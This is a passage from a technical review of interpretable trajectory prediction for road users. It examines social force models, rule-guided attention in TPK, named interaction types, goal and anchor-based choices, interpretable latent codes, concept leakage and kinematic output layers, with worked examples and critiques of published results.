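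A social force model is easy to follow, but someone has to choose its constants. In a bachelor's thesis, *Prior Knowledge Integration for Feasible and Interpretable Trajectory Prediction*, Baden (2024) notes that accuracy depends heavily on these constants and that the best values differ between datasets and sometimes between scenes. The model also needs each pedestrian's preferred speed, which isn't in the recording.

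Neural Social Physics, which Yue, Manocha and Wang presented in 2022, uses neural networks to estimate where a pedestrian is heading, how strongly that goal attracts them and how strongly each neighbour repels them. The force equation turns these estimates into an acceleration, and another learned component adds random variation that the forces don't capture. Yue and colleagues report that the model still produced plausible paths in crowds two to five times as dense as those in its test data.

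A person can still see how much of the acceleration came from each neighbour, apart from the random component, but why the network produced a particular strength is as obscure as in any other network. The same motion can also be divided in more than one way. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² could be 0.8 from the goal and −0.3 from a neighbour, or 0.6 and −0.1. Training compares only the resulting path with the recording, so it may not determine the split. The equation shows accurately which terms the model added, but the −0.3 is not a measurement of the pedestrian's actual reaction to the neighbour.

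Social forces suit pedestrians better than cars because a pedestrian can sidestep in almost any direction, while a driver mostly has to follow a lane. The original repulsion also doesn't depend on the target's own speed or heading, so a car just in front of the target can get the same score as one just behind.

### A hand-written rule inside an attention layer

*TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) adapts the social force idea to mixed traffic and uses it to guide attention. It builds on HPTR, a transformer-based predictor whose attention sometimes looked wrong. In one scene, HPTR gave very little weight to the car directly in front of the target and a large weight to one far behind. In an example from Baden's thesis, a version with an added interaction layer gave a weight of 0.47 to an invalid agent, an entry that corresponded to no usable road user.

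TPK ends its encoder with an attention layer between road users. It uses separate copies of the layer for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists because 92 per cent of the target agents in Argoverse 2 are vehicles, and a shared layer would mostly learn how vehicles interact. Baden found that adding these separate layers to HPTR reduced the final error for cyclists from 1.93 to 1.82 m but raised the average error for pedestrians from 0.44 to 0.49 m.

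A hand-written rule, the directed-gradient social force model (DG-SFM), then scores each neighbour j of the target i. It has two parts:

βᴬ = V(rⱼ; rᵢ, vᵢ),

βᴮ = V(rᵢ*; rⱼ*, vⱼ) − V(rᵢ; rⱼ, vⱼ).

V(r; r′, v′) is the strength at position r of the potential around a road user at r′ with velocity v′. Baden and colleagues stretched the potential into an egg shape that extends further ahead of a moving road user than behind. The first part of the rule is therefore high if the neighbour is in the target's way. In the second part, the starred positions are where the target and neighbour will be one second later if they keep their velocities. This part is positive if the target is moving deeper into the neighbour's potential and negative if it is leaving. The rule adds the two parts with fixed weights and rescales the results for all neighbours so that they sum to 1.

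These scores are supposed to match human intuition, and in many scenes they probably do. A car approaching fast from behind gets a high score, and a parked car that the target has already passed gets a low one. But Baden's thesis also lowers the score of anyone standing still, on the grounds that standing often means they have yielded or are inactive. This reduction would apply to P, who is waiting at the kerb and might step out, and a careful driver might well disagree with lowering P's score.

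The next question is how to combine the rule with the attention weights. Suppose A has a third neighbour, C, a car far behind it. The network has learned to give C most of the weight, while the rule favours B:

| Neighbour | Learned weight | Rule | Multiplied | With a gate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, far behind | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| P, at the kerb | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| B, in front | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

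The first method, multiply-and-renormalize, multiplies each neighbour's rule score by its learned weight and divides by the sum of the products. The products are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, which sum to 0.19, so B gets 0.07 / 0.19 ≈ 0.37. The three results are almost equal because the learned weights nearly cancel the rule. Training could produce this cancellation, since it adjusts the weights to whatever works after the multiplication. It could not cancel a rule score of zero, because the product would be zero for any learned weight.

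The second method uses a gate g between 0 and 1:

α_combined = gα_learned + (1 − g)β.

At 0.5 this is a plain average. In TPK, a small network computes a separate gate for each neighbour, and the layer then rescales the results to sum to 1. A gate of 1 would switch the rule off, so Baden and colleagues added a term to the training loss that measures how far the combined weights are from the rule. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

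D(β ‖ α) = Σⱼ βⱼ log(βⱼ/αⱼ).

In the example, the divergence is about 1.10 when the gate is 1, 0.22 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 0. TPK divides the divergence by the number of neighbours and weights it by 0.1 in the loss. In early trials with equal weights for all loss terms, training reduced the divergence almost to zero but did little to improve the predicted paths.

The rule is therefore only a soft constraint. It is looser still because a transformer layer usually computes several sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel, and the loss applies to their average. If the rule assigns 0.5 each to B and P, one head could attend only to B and another only to P, and their average would still match the rule.

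### Does agreement with the rule explain the forecast?

Baden and colleagues measured interpretability as the correlation between prediction error (minADE with six modes) and divergence from the rule. A scene's divergence is the average absolute difference between the attention weights and the rule's scores. In the example, the differences are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, so the divergence is 0.4. The other rules in the comparison were SKGACN's, an earlier one for pedestrians, and one that uses only distance.

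| Model | Rule | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule built in | SKGACN | 0.03 |
| No rule built in | DG-SFM | 0.13 |
| Multiplication | SKGACN | 0.14 |
| Gate and loss | SKGACN | 0.22 |
| Gate and loss | DG-SFM | 0.23 |
| Gate and loss | Distance only | −0.13 |
| Final TPK model | DG-SFM | 0.12 |

Baden and colleagues conclude that errors tend to occur when the model's attention departs from human reasoning, and that building in the rule strengthens this link. They suggest that a system could one day alert a safety driver when the divergence is large. The second row is the most interesting because that model never received the rule, yet its errors were still somewhat linked to the divergence.

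These correlations are weak, however. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation in error, and 0.23 for about 5 per cent. With some 25,000 scenes, even such small values are statistically significant, but an alarm based on them would miss many bad forecasts and go off for many good ones. In the final model, which also has kinematic layers in its decoder, the correlation falls back to 0.12, slightly below that of the model without any rule. Baden and colleagues also dismiss the −0.13 for the distance rule as not meaningful, although it is the same size as the 0.13 that they treat as evidence. Where possible, they calculated the divergence from both the learned and the combined weights, and kept whichever correlated more strongly.

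A correlation also can't show that misplaced attention caused the errors. A busy junction might make A hard to predict and, separately, make the attention weights differ from the rule. A higher correlation doesn't mean that the weights agree more closely with the rule, either. If they matched it perfectly in every scene, the divergence would always be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

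An experiment in Baden's thesis is more informative about faithfulness. After training models with the SKGACN rule, Baden replaced the rule's scores with deliberately wrong ones and measured minADE again:

| Scores given to the trained model | Multiplication (m) | Gate and loss (m) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| All weight on one random neighbour | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Random scores | 0.86 | 0.82 |
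| Equal scores | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Random scores made the gated model slightly more accurate. Baden sees this partly as a strength, since the gate can fall back on the learned weights when the rule is wrong. But he also acknowledges that the whole interaction layer may have little influence, because many targets drive straight on and most of the information can bypass the layer. The accuracy results are averages, so individual forecasts may have changed substantially in both directions. Even so, it would be rash to tell someone that A brakes because the rule gave B a score of 0.7, if a random number would have done as well on average.

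In HPTR, information about P can also bypass the guided layer. After the encoder finishes, the decoder again collects information from the embeddings of all road users and map elements, so P can influence A's forecast whatever weight it had in the guided layer. The guided weights correctly describe one mixing step, but not the whole path from P to the forecast.

Agreement with the rule is evidence of plausibility. The rule stands in for a person's judgement, and training rewards the network for matching it, so the weights will look sensible whether or not the forecast depends on them. Correcting the 0.6 weight on car C may even remove a useful warning, because the network could still use C's track through the decoder and the weights would no longer show this odd dependence.

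HPTR predicts about equally well with a rule that matches intuition and one that doesn't, so accuracy doesn't settle the choice between them either. Plain HPTR and HPTR with the gated DG-SFM rule both had a minADE of 0.82 m, and HPTR with the distance rule had 0.83 m.

### Named kinds of interaction

Other designers have tried to make the kind of interaction readable rather than its strength. Many interactions between cars already fall into familiar categories, such as following the car in front or giving way to one that is changing lanes. Grounded Relational Inference, which Tang describes, builds such categories into the graph by giving each edge a type. Each type has a reward function that scores how well a car's motion fits that behaviour. The network infers the types from observed motion and has to reproduce that motion using the corresponding rewards.

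The "following" type gets its meaning from a formula that affects the predicted motion, not only from its name. Tang tested the method on simulated and recorded scenes of car-following and lane-changing. Some tests went beyond the training conditions, for example by placing the leading car behind the one that was supposed to follow it. This is a good way to check whether an edge type depends on the relation it is named after or only on the cars' identities.

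Pedestrians have fewer fixed roles, so the categories are harder to define. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined theirs by hand in *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling*. Their model, InSyn, divides the area within 2 m of a pedestrian into four quarters and labels each quarter "No Neighbor", "In Sync" or "Conflict". It combines each label with the distance to the nearest person in that quarter, then takes the maximum over the quarters.

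A quarter is "In Sync" if its nearest neighbour is the same person as one step (0.4 s) earlier, and "Conflict" if a different person is now the nearest. This is much simpler than the names suggest, which is people walking together or getting in each other's way. For example, if two people walk straight at each other at 1.25 m/s each, the gap shrinks by a metre per step. When the second person first appears 1.8 m away, the state is "Conflict". One step later they are 0.8 m apart and about to collide, but the state is "In Sync" because the nearest neighbour hasn't changed.

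The states seem to help the predictions. On ETH and UCY, InSyn's average error for the best of 20 forecasts was 0.26 m. Removing the states raised it to 0.33 m, and removing either the division into quarters or both components raised it to 0.36 m. These results support the claim that a new nearest neighbour is useful information, particularly when the model also receives which side that person is on. They don't show that the "Conflict" state represents actual conflict, so "New nearest neighbour" would be a more accurate name.

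Shi's model instead learns its categories without labels. It assigns each edge to one of three interaction types, and a clustering term in the loss encourages edges of the same type to have similar embeddings. Shi named the types by counting how often each occurred in four simple situations. The third type was most common when two people approached each other at close range, so Shi calls it aggressive. The second, which Shi calls mild, was concentrated among people walking side by side. The first occurred fairly evenly in all four situations, and Shi recommends interpreting it as little or no interaction.

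That last inference is doubtful, because a type that turns up everywhere could equally be a catch-all for whatever doesn't fit the other two. The counts show that the types track relative position and direction, but they don't show that an "aggressive" neighbour makes the target change course more than a "mild" one. Testing that would require switching an edge's type by hand and checking how the forecast changes.

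The types improved accuracy. With one forecast per pedestrian, the average error was 0.41 m with types and 0.58 m with ordinary attention. Shi also claims that the clustering term improves accuracy, but the reported results contradict this, since adding the term raised the error to 0.46 m. The term may still produce tidier groups.

Interaction layers designed for pedestrians don't transfer easily to cars. A pedestrian takes more than a second to walk InSyn's 2 m radius, but a car at 10 m/s crosses it in 0.2 s. The SKGACN rule largely discounts people behind the target, which makes sense on a pavement but not for a driver about to change lanes.

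### Separating planning from reaction

A 2026 model for both cars and pedestrians divides influence by its role in the target's decision. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition*, assume that people first make a plan that takes into account what others will probably do, and then adjust it as things happen. Their model, INTraJ, accordingly produces two paths. The reference path represents the plan, and the full path is an ordinary forecast from the whole scene. The difference between them counts as the reaction, and a learned gate g determines how much of it to keep:

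final path = reference + g × (full − reference).

If the reference puts A at 27 m after three seconds and the full path puts it at 21 m, the reaction is −6 m. With g = 0.5, the final forecast is 24 m. This appears easy to read as A planning to be at 27 m and holding back by 3 m because of its surroundings.

But the reaction is just the difference between two forecasts. It may contain A's response to P, but also an error in the reference path or a bend in the road that only the full path captures. Training doesn't separate these. It pushes the reference towards a smoothed version of A's actual path, which already includes any braking for P that is gradual enough to survive the smoothing.

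On Argoverse 2, adding INTraJ to an existing predictor, QCNet, reduced the average error of its most likely forecast from 1.69 to 1.63 m. The reference path alone had an error of 1.75 m. Adding the full reaction without a gate gave 1.69 m again, as expected, because the reference cancels out when g = 1 and only the full path remains. The improvement therefore comes from blending two forecasts, which can help even if neither corresponds to a plan or a reaction.

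Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the neighbours' predicted futures, which feed into the reference path. On pedestrian data, the errors rose gradually with the noise. This shows that the model tolerates imperfect predictions of its neighbours, but not that the reaction term tracks them. Deleting P and checking whether the −6 m shrinks would be a more direct test.

One version of INTraJ computes a "pure intent" embedding for A from only A's own track and the map, so other road users cannot affect it. People cannot read this embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the model mixes in information about the neighbours before it decodes the readable reference path. Neither path therefore shows how the model would predict A to drive on an empty road.

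## Goals, manoeuvres and latent codes as readable intermediate steps

Unlike INTraJ, which computes an unreadable embedding of intent, other models must choose something readable before they compute a path: an end point, a manoeuvre such as a left turn, or a stored path from a list. In the opening scene, such a model would first choose "A brakes" and then predict A's position at each moment. How much the choice explains depends on how the model makes it and on whether the rest of the network has to follow it.

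### Scoring goals with a formula

A discrete choice model predicts which option a person will pick from a list. It gives each option k a score, called a utility:

U_k = Σ_d β_d b_dk + ε_k.

Each b_dk is a measured property of the option, such as how far it departs from the car's present heading, and β_d is the weight of that property. The random term ε_k covers everything that the properties miss. The model assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility. If the random terms follow a standard bell-like distribution (extreme value type I), the probability of each option is

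P(k) = exp(u_k) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ),

where u_k is the utility without its random term. Suppose that the formula gives car A's three options the utilities in the second column below:

| Option | Utility from formula | Probability | Learned term | Total | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Keep speed | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Turn off | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.06 |

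With the formula alone, a person can trace the 0.55 for braking back to the properties and their weights. If a neural network adds 1.5 to the utility of keeping speed, that option becomes the most probable, but nobody can tell why the network added that amount. The formula still determines the odds between the other two options, so braking remains about 4.5 times as probable as turning off. In practice the network adds a term to every option, so those odds can't be traced back to the properties and weights either.

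Ghoul, Yahiaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Goal-Based model for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Interactive Scenarios*, built such a combination for cars. They took the idea from a 2021 pedestrian model by Kothari, Sifringer and Alahi, and added a separate step that predicts the goal before the path. The candidate goals are 15 possible positions three seconds ahead, arranged in a fan in front of the target agent. The formula uses three properties of each goal: how far it departs from the current heading, how many neighbours are in that direction, and whether a neighbour is coming head-on. A network with attention adds its own term for each goal. An LSTM decoder then uses an embedding of the scene to produce a path for each of the six best goals.

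The model was tested without the map on INTERACTION, a set of recordings from junctions, roundabouts and motorway merges. The last column gives the share of forecasts that run into a neighbour's recorded path.

| How the model scores goals | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | 0.23 | 0.69 | 6.1% |
| Network only | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.5% |
| Formula only | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.4% |
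| Formula and network | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.4% |

Nearly all of the drop in collisions comes from using goals, regardless of how they are scored. More surprisingly, a formula using three hand-written properties did as well as the network. This contradicts Ghoul and colleagues' conclusion that the formula alone performs worst, which holds only for the other versions they tried. The test is lenient, though, because the decoder receives six of the 15 goals. Even a crude ranking will often include a good goal, and the decoder can use the scene embedding to make up for a poor one.

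Fitted alone, the readable formula gave a weight of −6.7 to departing from the current heading and −0.7 to head-on neighbours. In the combined model, these weights shrank to −2.3 and −0.3, apparently because the network had learned much of what the formula captured on its own. The network's input includes the tracks from which the formula calculates its properties, so the split between the two is partly arbitrary, as it was with social forces.

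Ghoul and colleagues expected the third weight to be negative, meaning that drivers avoid directions with many neighbours, but the fitted weight was 1.2, so the model favoured those directions. They suggest that many cars may have been heading for the same place. When they counted neighbours at their expected positions three seconds later and dropped the head-on property, the weight became slightly negative. In an ordinary network, the reversed rule would have gone unnoticed.

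A decision tree can make the choice readable without a learned term beside it. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to measured quantities. For A, it might check whether the car is in a turning lane and then whether it is travelling below 5 m/s, and a person could follow these checks to the result. Ghoul and colleagues cite GRIT, a 2021 method by Brewitt and colleagues that uses learned trees to recognise goals such as "straight-on", "turn left", "u-turn" and "stop". These labels are easy to understand but coarse. "Stop" doesn't distinguish stopping behind B from stopping for P. A planner also needs positions, so another component has to turn the label into a path.

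### Choosing from stored paths

A model can also choose a complete path from a fixed list. *Interpretable Long Term Waypoint-Based Trajectory Prediction Model* (2023) describes MultiPath and CoverNet as selecting a stored path, called an anchor, and then estimating an offset from it. A person can draw the anchor on a map and see roughly what the model has selected. But if nothing limits the offset, it can turn an anchor in which A holds its speed and reaches 30 m into a forecast in which A brakes and ends at 21 m. On INTERACTION, Ghoul and colleagues report a minADE of 0.30 m and a minFDE of 0.99 m for MultiPath, both well above their own model's errors.

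The list also has to contain the right paths. *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) points out that lists sampled from recordings contain too much ordinary driving and tend to miss rare, dangerous manoeuvres. Its model has a "motion bank" of 4,096 paths from the training data. An earlier network gave each path an embedding, with similar paths close together.

To make a forecast, the model starts with six learned queries. Each query collects information from the target's track and its neighbours. The model compares the result with every embedding in the bank and retrieves the best match. Picking one item normally blocks training, because a tiny change in the query usually leaves the pick unchanged, so there is no useful gradient. The model therefore uses only the best match when it predicts, but calculates training updates as if it had blended all the paths, weighted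 by how well they matched. A decoder then combines the six retrieved paths with the map, the traffic light and the rest of the scene, and outputs six forecasts.

Hard choices were also more accurate. When Vivekanandan and colleagues let the model blend embeddings from the bank instead, minADE on Argoverse 2 rose from 0.67 to 0.70 m. A blend is harder to interpret too, because it corresponds to no path in the bank.

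On the Argoverse 2 test set, the model had a minADE of 0.69 m and a minFDE of 1.33 m. These errors were lower than HPTR's (0.73 and 1.43 m) but higher than those of DeMo, the best model in the comparison (0.61 and 1.17 m). The model was weaker at assigning probabilities. On Waymo's recordings, its two versions scored 0.29 and 0.34 on mean average precision, which is higher when a model gives high confidence to the right path, while the older MTR scored 0.42. Vivekanandan and colleagues attribute the low scores to poorly calibrated confidences. They also acknowledge that the bank describes pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely, because most of its paths come from vehicles.

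The paper calls its own decoding phase a black box, which is more accurate than its claim to eliminate the black box. The decoder computes a new path rather than adding a correction to the retrieved one, and nothing forces the two to be similar. The model could retrieve a braking path for A and then forecast that A will hold its speed. Reducing the bank to 11 per cent of its size raised minADE only from 0.67 to 0.69 m. Perhaps the remaining paths still covered most situations, but the decoder may also have compensated for worse matches. Precision fell more, from 0.29 to 0.20.

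Their account of what guides the retrieval has a similar problem. The queries give about 42 per cent of their attention to neighbours and less than 8 per cent to the target's own track, with most of the rest going to an empty slot. Vivekanandan and colleagues infer that the model relies mainly on neighbours. But activating the gate for the target's track reduced minADE from 0.73 to 0.67 m, and adding the gate for neighbours reduced it by less than 1 cm more. On that evidence, the target's track contributed more to accuracy despite receiving much less attention.

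### Giving latent codes a meaning

Goals and stored paths are readable because a person can draw them. Many predictors instead compress the scene into a latent code, a short list of numbers that the decoder expands into a path. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs an average and a spread for each number. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution, so it has to work with slightly noisy codes. What the numbers stand for usually depends on how the encoder and decoder are trained together, and it need not match anything people have a word for.

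*Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space* (Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues, 2021) gives each number in the latent code a meaning by replacing the learned decoder with fixed motion equations. The first of the three numbers is the car's acceleration along the road. The second, λ, sets how far and in which direction the car moves sideways, and the third sets μ, which controls how abruptly it does so. The training data contains no labels for these values. The encoder learns to output a plausible acceleration as its first number because the equations always use that number as an acceleration.

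On recordings from German motorways, this model and an ordinary VAE both forecast five seconds ahead with a sideways error of at most about 2.85 m in 95 per cent of cases. The readable model needed 30,020 learned parameters, compared with 214,613 for the ordinary VAE. However, the ordinary VAE also had to compress the scene into three numbers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy, if any, the readable model loses relative to a network without that limit.

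A person can check three numbers more easily than the 125 positions of the finished path. Neumeier and colleagues suggest rejecting any forecast in which the absolute value of λ is 8 or more, since normal motorway driving stays below that. However, the sideways drift depends on both λ and μ. With λ = 8 and μ = 0.1, the equations produce a drift of about 1 m over five seconds. With λ = 4 and μ = 0.2, they produce almost the same drift, but only the first forecast would fail the check.

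Neumeier and colleagues also used λ and μ to decide whether the model predicted a lane change. They compared two versions with the same fixed decoder, one trained as a VAE and the other as a plain autoencoder without the random draws. The two had similar path errors, and both identified 76 per cent of manoeuvres on average. But the VAE version recognised lane-keeping in 79 per cent of cases and the plain version in only 58 per cent, because its values of λ were less accurate. Path errors alone would not have shown that the VAE version's λ was more trustworthy.

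Designers can also use labels to give the code its meaning, while leaving the decoder free to learn. Tang turns knowledge about social interaction into pseudo-labels. A rule generates these labels, so nobody has to annotate each scene. It might, for example, mark whether car A or another car went through a junction first. Training would then reward the model for using one code when A goes first and another when it goes second. This is a soft constraint, so the decoder could still ignore the code. Tang compares the goals the model predicts under two different code values, which is a sensible check because an ignored code would give the same goals for both.

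Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, use a code with a meaning from psychology. Social value orientation measures how much weight people give to their own benefit and to that of others. SocialTraj expresses it as an angle α in a reward formula:

R = R_own cos α + R_others sin α.

At an angle of 0°, a driver cares only about their own reward, at 45° they weigh their own and other people's rewards equally, and at 90° they care only about other people's. The model estimates the angle by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. A diffusion model then turns random noise into a path, step by step, using the angle, the past tracks and the automated car's planned path.

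On NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings, SocialTraj had a minADE of 0.28 m, compared with 0.35 m for the best competing model. Without the angle and the planned path, its error was 0.41 m. With the planned path and a fixed angle of 45° for every driver, it was 0.31 m. Estimating each driver's orientation therefore accounted for about 3 cm of the 13 cm improvement.

One of the paper's examples raises doubts about the angle's meaning. A car slows down to merge in front of a slower one, and after about six seconds both speed up. The merging car's angle rises towards 135°, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as mutual benefit, while the other car's angle falls towards 22.5°, which they interpret as renewed self-interest. Both interpretations are plausible, but they give opposite meanings to the same behaviour. By the formula, a driver at 135° would also give their own reward a weight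 of −0.71 and so would prefer to be worse off, which fits poorly with someone accelerating onto a clear road.

The other car's own angle had risen to about 135° earlier, while it was driving slowly, and Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that it was making room. But a driver stuck in a queue would also be slow, and the estimator's input, as they describe it, is the car's own positions, speed and acceleration, which may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

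### Concept leakage

A named variable can also carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a network has to pass its forecast for A through one number, the probability that A will brake. After training, that number might be 0.70 when there is no pedestrian and 0.71 when P is at the kerb, and the decoder might learn to predict earlier braking for A whenever it receives 0.71. A person would read both numbers as "A will probably brake", although the second decimal place also encodes whether P is at the kerb. Training can produce this leakage simply because the extra detail improves the forecast.

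One remedy is to make the variable coarser. If the decoder receives only "brake" or "don't brake", there is no second decimal place to carry extra information. A choice among 15 goals can carry at most log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, and a choice among 4,096 stored paths can carry 12, which still leaves some room for leakage. If the stored paths include twenty very similar braking paths, the network could learn to pick one of them only when P is present. The random draws in a VAE also reduce leakage, because their noise masks differences smaller than its spread.

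Leakage also requires a decoder that can learn the hidden code. Designers can prevent this by training the decoder separately, on correct values of the named variable instead of the encoder's outputs, or by using a fixed decoder, as Neumeier and colleagues did. If their encoder changes the acceleration by 0.01 m/s², the forecast position after five seconds moves by 12.5 cm, and the change can have no other effect.

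None of these remedies helps if information can bypass the named variable. In the motion-bank model, the decoder receives each retrieved path together with the query that retrieved it, and that query already contains unnamed information about the neighbours. The decoder also uses an embedding of the whole scene. The decoders of Ghoul and colleagues and of SocialTraj also receive scene information besides the named goal or angle. An engineer can test for a bypass by holding the named variable fixed and deleting P. If the forecast changes, P is influencing it by another route, and finding out what form that influence takes would require looking inside the trained network.

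Neumeier and colleagues' model would pass this test by construction, since the decoder receives only the three numbers and the car's current speed. But this restriction leaves the model with one acceleration for the whole five seconds, so it can't forecast that a car will brake and then speed up again. Designers usually leave a bypass around the named variables because they want forecasts that those variables can't express.

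### Do named intentions help people?

Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Modal Motion Prediction*, asked people whether they found intentions easier to interpret than paths. They added an intention layer to DenseTNT, a predictor that outputs a set of possible end points. The layer groups the end points by lane and gives each group a probability and an ellipse showing the uncertainty. It also discards end points that are off the road or in an oncoming lane. Adding the layer reduced the share of predictions that went against the traffic from almost 7 per cent to zero.

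The layer groups end points that the network has already predicted, so these intentions summarise the forecast and can't explain why the network predicted those points. In the opening scene, the grouping would also hide the important difference between A braking and holding its speed. A ends up at 21 m if it brakes and at 30 m if it holds its speed, but both points are in the same lane, so the layer would merge them into one intention with a long ellipse.

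The survey had 39 participants, all technical experts. They rated how interpretable different displays were on a five-point scale.

| Displays compared | Mean ratings | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| One path or several, nuScenes | 3.41 and 4.18 | Yes |
| Three paths or ten | 3.82 and 3.64 | No |
| Two seconds ahead or six | 2.87 and 4.33 | Yes |
| One path or several, Argoverse | 3.28 and 3.59 | No |
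| Paths or intentions | 3.21 and 4.10 | Yes |

When they had to choose, 87 per cent of participants preferred intentions to paths. Many explained that people think in terms of manoeuvres rather than exact positions, though five participants found the intentions more confusing.

It is hard to tell how much of this preference was due to the intentions themselves, because they had colour-coded probabilities and DenseTNT's twelve paths had none. The layer had also removed the wrong-way predictions. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues attribute the weak result in the fourth row to the missing probabilities. A fairer comparison would have shown probabilities on both displays.

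The participants also judged how understandable the displays seemed, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A more direct test of their understanding would have been to ask them to predict when the model would be wrong. Some answers suggest that people were also rating their trust in the system. In the comparison of three paths with ten, 41 per cent chose ten as more interpretable, and the most common argument was that ten paths might be hard for a person to read but seemed more reliable for the system.

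## Motion models built into the output

The fixed decoder of Neumeier and colleagues gave a car one acceleration for the whole five seconds. A kinematic layer is also a fixed motion equation at the end of the network, but it takes a new acceleration and steering value at every time step. The network predicts these values, which represent the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, and the layer uses them to calculate where the car goes.

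Many predictors output coordinates directly, without requiring successive coordinates to fit the way a car moves. In *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) tested such a network on recordings from several American cities. They found that no real car could follow 26 per cent of its forecasts, for instance because a turn was too tight. Adding a separate output for the car's heading reduced the share only to 20.7 per cent, because the headings did not have to match the positions. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) used a lenient test that rejected only turns with a radius below 3 m, although an ordinary saloon needs 4.5 to 6 m. Even so, every unconstrained learned model it compared failed on at least 16.5 per cent of forecasts.

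### From controls to positions

For cars, the usual equation is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. Let (x, y) be the position of the rear axle, ψ the heading, v the speed and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The network supplies the acceleration a and the steering angle δ, and the state changes at these rates:

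dx/dt = v cos ψ, dy/dt = v sin ψ, dψ/dt = (v/L) tan δ, dv/dt = a.

Suppose car A has a wheelbase of 2.8 m and is travelling at 10 m/s, and the network predicts a steering angle of 0.1 rad (about 6°) and no acceleration. The heading changes at 10 / 2.8 × tan 0.1 ≈ 0.36 rad/s, so in half a second A turns by about 0.18 rad, or 10°. It covers 5 m along an arc and ends up 4.97 m ahead of its starting point and 0.45 m to the side.

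The simplest way to compute this is to multiply each rate by the length of the time step and add the result to the state. With a single half-second step, A would move 5 m straight ahead before turning, so the layer would leave out the 0.45 m. Cui and colleagues used steps of 0.1 s, which would give 0.36 m in this example. Other layers use a formula for the exact arc.

Every operation in the layer is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in acceleration at one step would shift all later positions, and adjust the network to reduce the error. The loss still compares predicted positions with the recorded path, so the recordings do not need labels for each driver's steering and pedal inputs.

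The bicycle model ignores tyre slip. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) describes it as close to real vehicles at the moderate sideways accelerations of everyday driving, while *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that the gap between model and vehicle grows with speed and curvature.

### What the limits exclude

A kinematic model's equation guarantees very little unless the model's controls are limited. As Baden notes, without limits the model can reproduce any path, because absurd controls can produce an absurd path.

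Cui and colleagues cut off accelerations beyond 8 m/s² and steering angles beyond 45°. TPK, the predictor with the hand-written interaction rule, passes the network's raw output z through a squashing function instead:

a = 8 tanh z.

Since tanh z lies between −1 and 1, no setting of the weights can produce an acceleration of 9 m/s². TPK also limits the curvature of a car's path to 0.3 per metre, a value from *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021), so no car can turn with a radius below 3.3 m. Because the heading rate is curvature times speed, a parked car cannot rotate.

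These limits determine where A could be. If it starts at 10 m/s on a straight lane, it will be between 6 and 14 m ahead after one second, and between 6.25 and 66 m ahead after three. If B keeps its speed, it will be 40 m from A's starting point by then, so the possible forecasts include both stopping well behind B and driving through it. The limits exclude motion the vehicle cannot perform, but they do not account for other road users or the edge of the road.

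The limits also cover only the quantities that someone thought to limit. TPK's limits allow a curvature of 0.3 per metre at 10 m/s, which means a sideways acceleration of 10² × 0.3 = 30 m/s², about three times gravity. An ordinary car would slide long before reaching that. *Temporally-Continuous Probabilistic Prediction using Polynomial Trajectory Parameterization* (2020) found that a kinematic model without a limit on sideways acceleration produced a considerable number of forecasts with unrealistic sideways accelerations. The model's other limits may also have distorted its forecasts, since their highest forward accelerations bunched around 1 and 5 m/s².

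A feasible forecast can still be badly wrong. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, the forecasts from a filter that just extrapolated each car's current motion were all feasible, but their error after six seconds was 10.58 m, compared with 4.25 m for the unconstrained network.

### Different equations for cars and pedestrians

The bicycle model needs each car's wheelbase, which the automated car has to estimate from its sensors. *Trajectron++* (2020) avoids this estimate by using the unicycle model, which treats the car as a single steerable wheel. The network predicts the heading rate ω directly, so the third equation becomes dψ/dt = ω. With ω = 0.36 rad/s, A follows the same arc as before. According to Okanovic and colleagues, the network outputs a probability distribution over the controls, and integrating the controls gives the predicted path.

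TPK uses the unicycle for cars and cyclists. For pedestrians there was no agreed model, so Baden and colleagues compared three. In the single integrator, the network predicts a velocity v and the layer adds it up:

p(t + Δt) = p(t) + vΔt.

This allows P to go from standing to sprinting within one step of 0.1 s. In the double integrator, the network predicts an acceleration in each direction, and the layer updates both position and velocity:

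p(t + Δt) = p(t) + v(t)Δt + ½a(Δt)², v(t + Δt) = v(t) + aΔt.

P can now change direction freely but needs time to build up speed. The unicycle model is the strictest of the three because it allows movement only along the current heading. P could not step sideways off the kerb. The model also rules out Baden's example of someone who stops, turns by 120° and walks on, as people often do.

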